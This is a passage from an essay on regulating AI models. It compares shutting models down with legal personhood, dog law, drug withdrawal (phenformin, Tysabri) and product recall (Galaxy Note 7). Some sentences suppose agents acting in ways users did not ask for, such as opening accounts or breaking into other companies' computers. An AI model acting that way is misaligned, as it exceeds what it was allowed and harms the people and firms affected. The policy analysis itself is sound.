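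Legal personhood raises the separate question of who must answer to a court. Weinstock suggests that AI systems might one day need something like incorporation so that they can sue and be sued. Pope Leo XIV warned AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. Legal history gives his warning some support. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that nonhuman legal persons, from companies to Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders. Those people can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced, but some AI agents have nobody in that role. If a model were a legal person, its provider could also try to escape an order by arguing that the order should have been addressed to the model.

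The Pope's warning is a good reason not to make models legal persons, but a much weaker one against preserving their weights. The law protects dogs from cruelty without making them legal persons or relieving their keepers of responsibility. Storing the weights costs little, and officials have practical reasons to prefer storage to deletion whether or not models have interests. The main danger is that someone might steal the stored copy. But a model's possible interests should not delay a pause, because a model that is not running presumably experiences nothing.

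Public affection may influence shutdown decisions sooner than any theory of consciousness. Darling expects laws protecting robots to follow arbitrary reactions, such as which robots people find cute, just as people came to sympathize with whales because they sing. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, devoted users protested, and the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. An order to shut down a well-loved chatbot could provoke a campaign like the one for Geronimo the alpaca, while a payroll agent would have few defenders.

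### Drug withdrawal and product recall

Drug regulators deal with identical products that millions of people rely on, made by companies that hold most of the data. In these respects, a large language model is more like a drug than a dog.

Dog law has no grace period like the one US officials can allow when they withdraw a drug, because few people depend on a dangerous dog for their health. Officials must normally offer a drug's manufacturer a hearing before they withdraw approval, but if the drug is an "imminent hazard" to public health, the health secretary can suspend approval at once and must then offer a fast hearing. In 1977, Secretary Joseph Califano used this power against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. He allowed up to 90 days for general sales to end so that doctors could move patients to other treatments.

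Drug law also offers an example of a suspended product returning under restrictions. In February 2005 the makers of Tysabri, a drug for multiple sclerosis, suspended sales after patients developed a rare brain infection. The drug came back in 2006, but only for patients enrolled in a monitoring programme. An AI agency could use the same approach for a model that is valuable to a few users but too risky for the public.

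The comparison with drugs is weaker on speed and conduct. Companies test a drug for years and may sell it for decades, while AI providers replace their models within months. Regulators often discover a drug's rarer side effects by comparing large numbers of patients, but this method doesn't help if a model's first serious harm is a catastrophe. An AI system can also act in ways a drug cannot, such as opening an account or breaking into another company's computers.

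Product recall is better suited to things that people already have at home. In 2016 Samsung recalled about 1.9 million Galaxy Note 7 phones in the United States because their batteries could catch fire. It prepared an update to disable unreturned phones by preventing them from charging. The carrier Verizon at first refused to distribute the update because some customers might have no other way to call for help. A provider whose model runs on customers' devices could disable it similarly if the devices still accepted updates. But someone running a downloaded copy of Kimi K2 could ignore such an update.

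Recalls usually begin with a defect, such as a bad battery. A failed safeguard is a defect of this kind, but a model with dangerous abilities may be working exactly as its maker intended. Dog law suits such a model better because its test is what the animal does and whether the keeper can control it. It is the best starting point for agents, which act in ways their users did not ask for. Drug law is probably the better guide for a chatbot that has done nothing unexpected but that many hospitals and businesses rely on.
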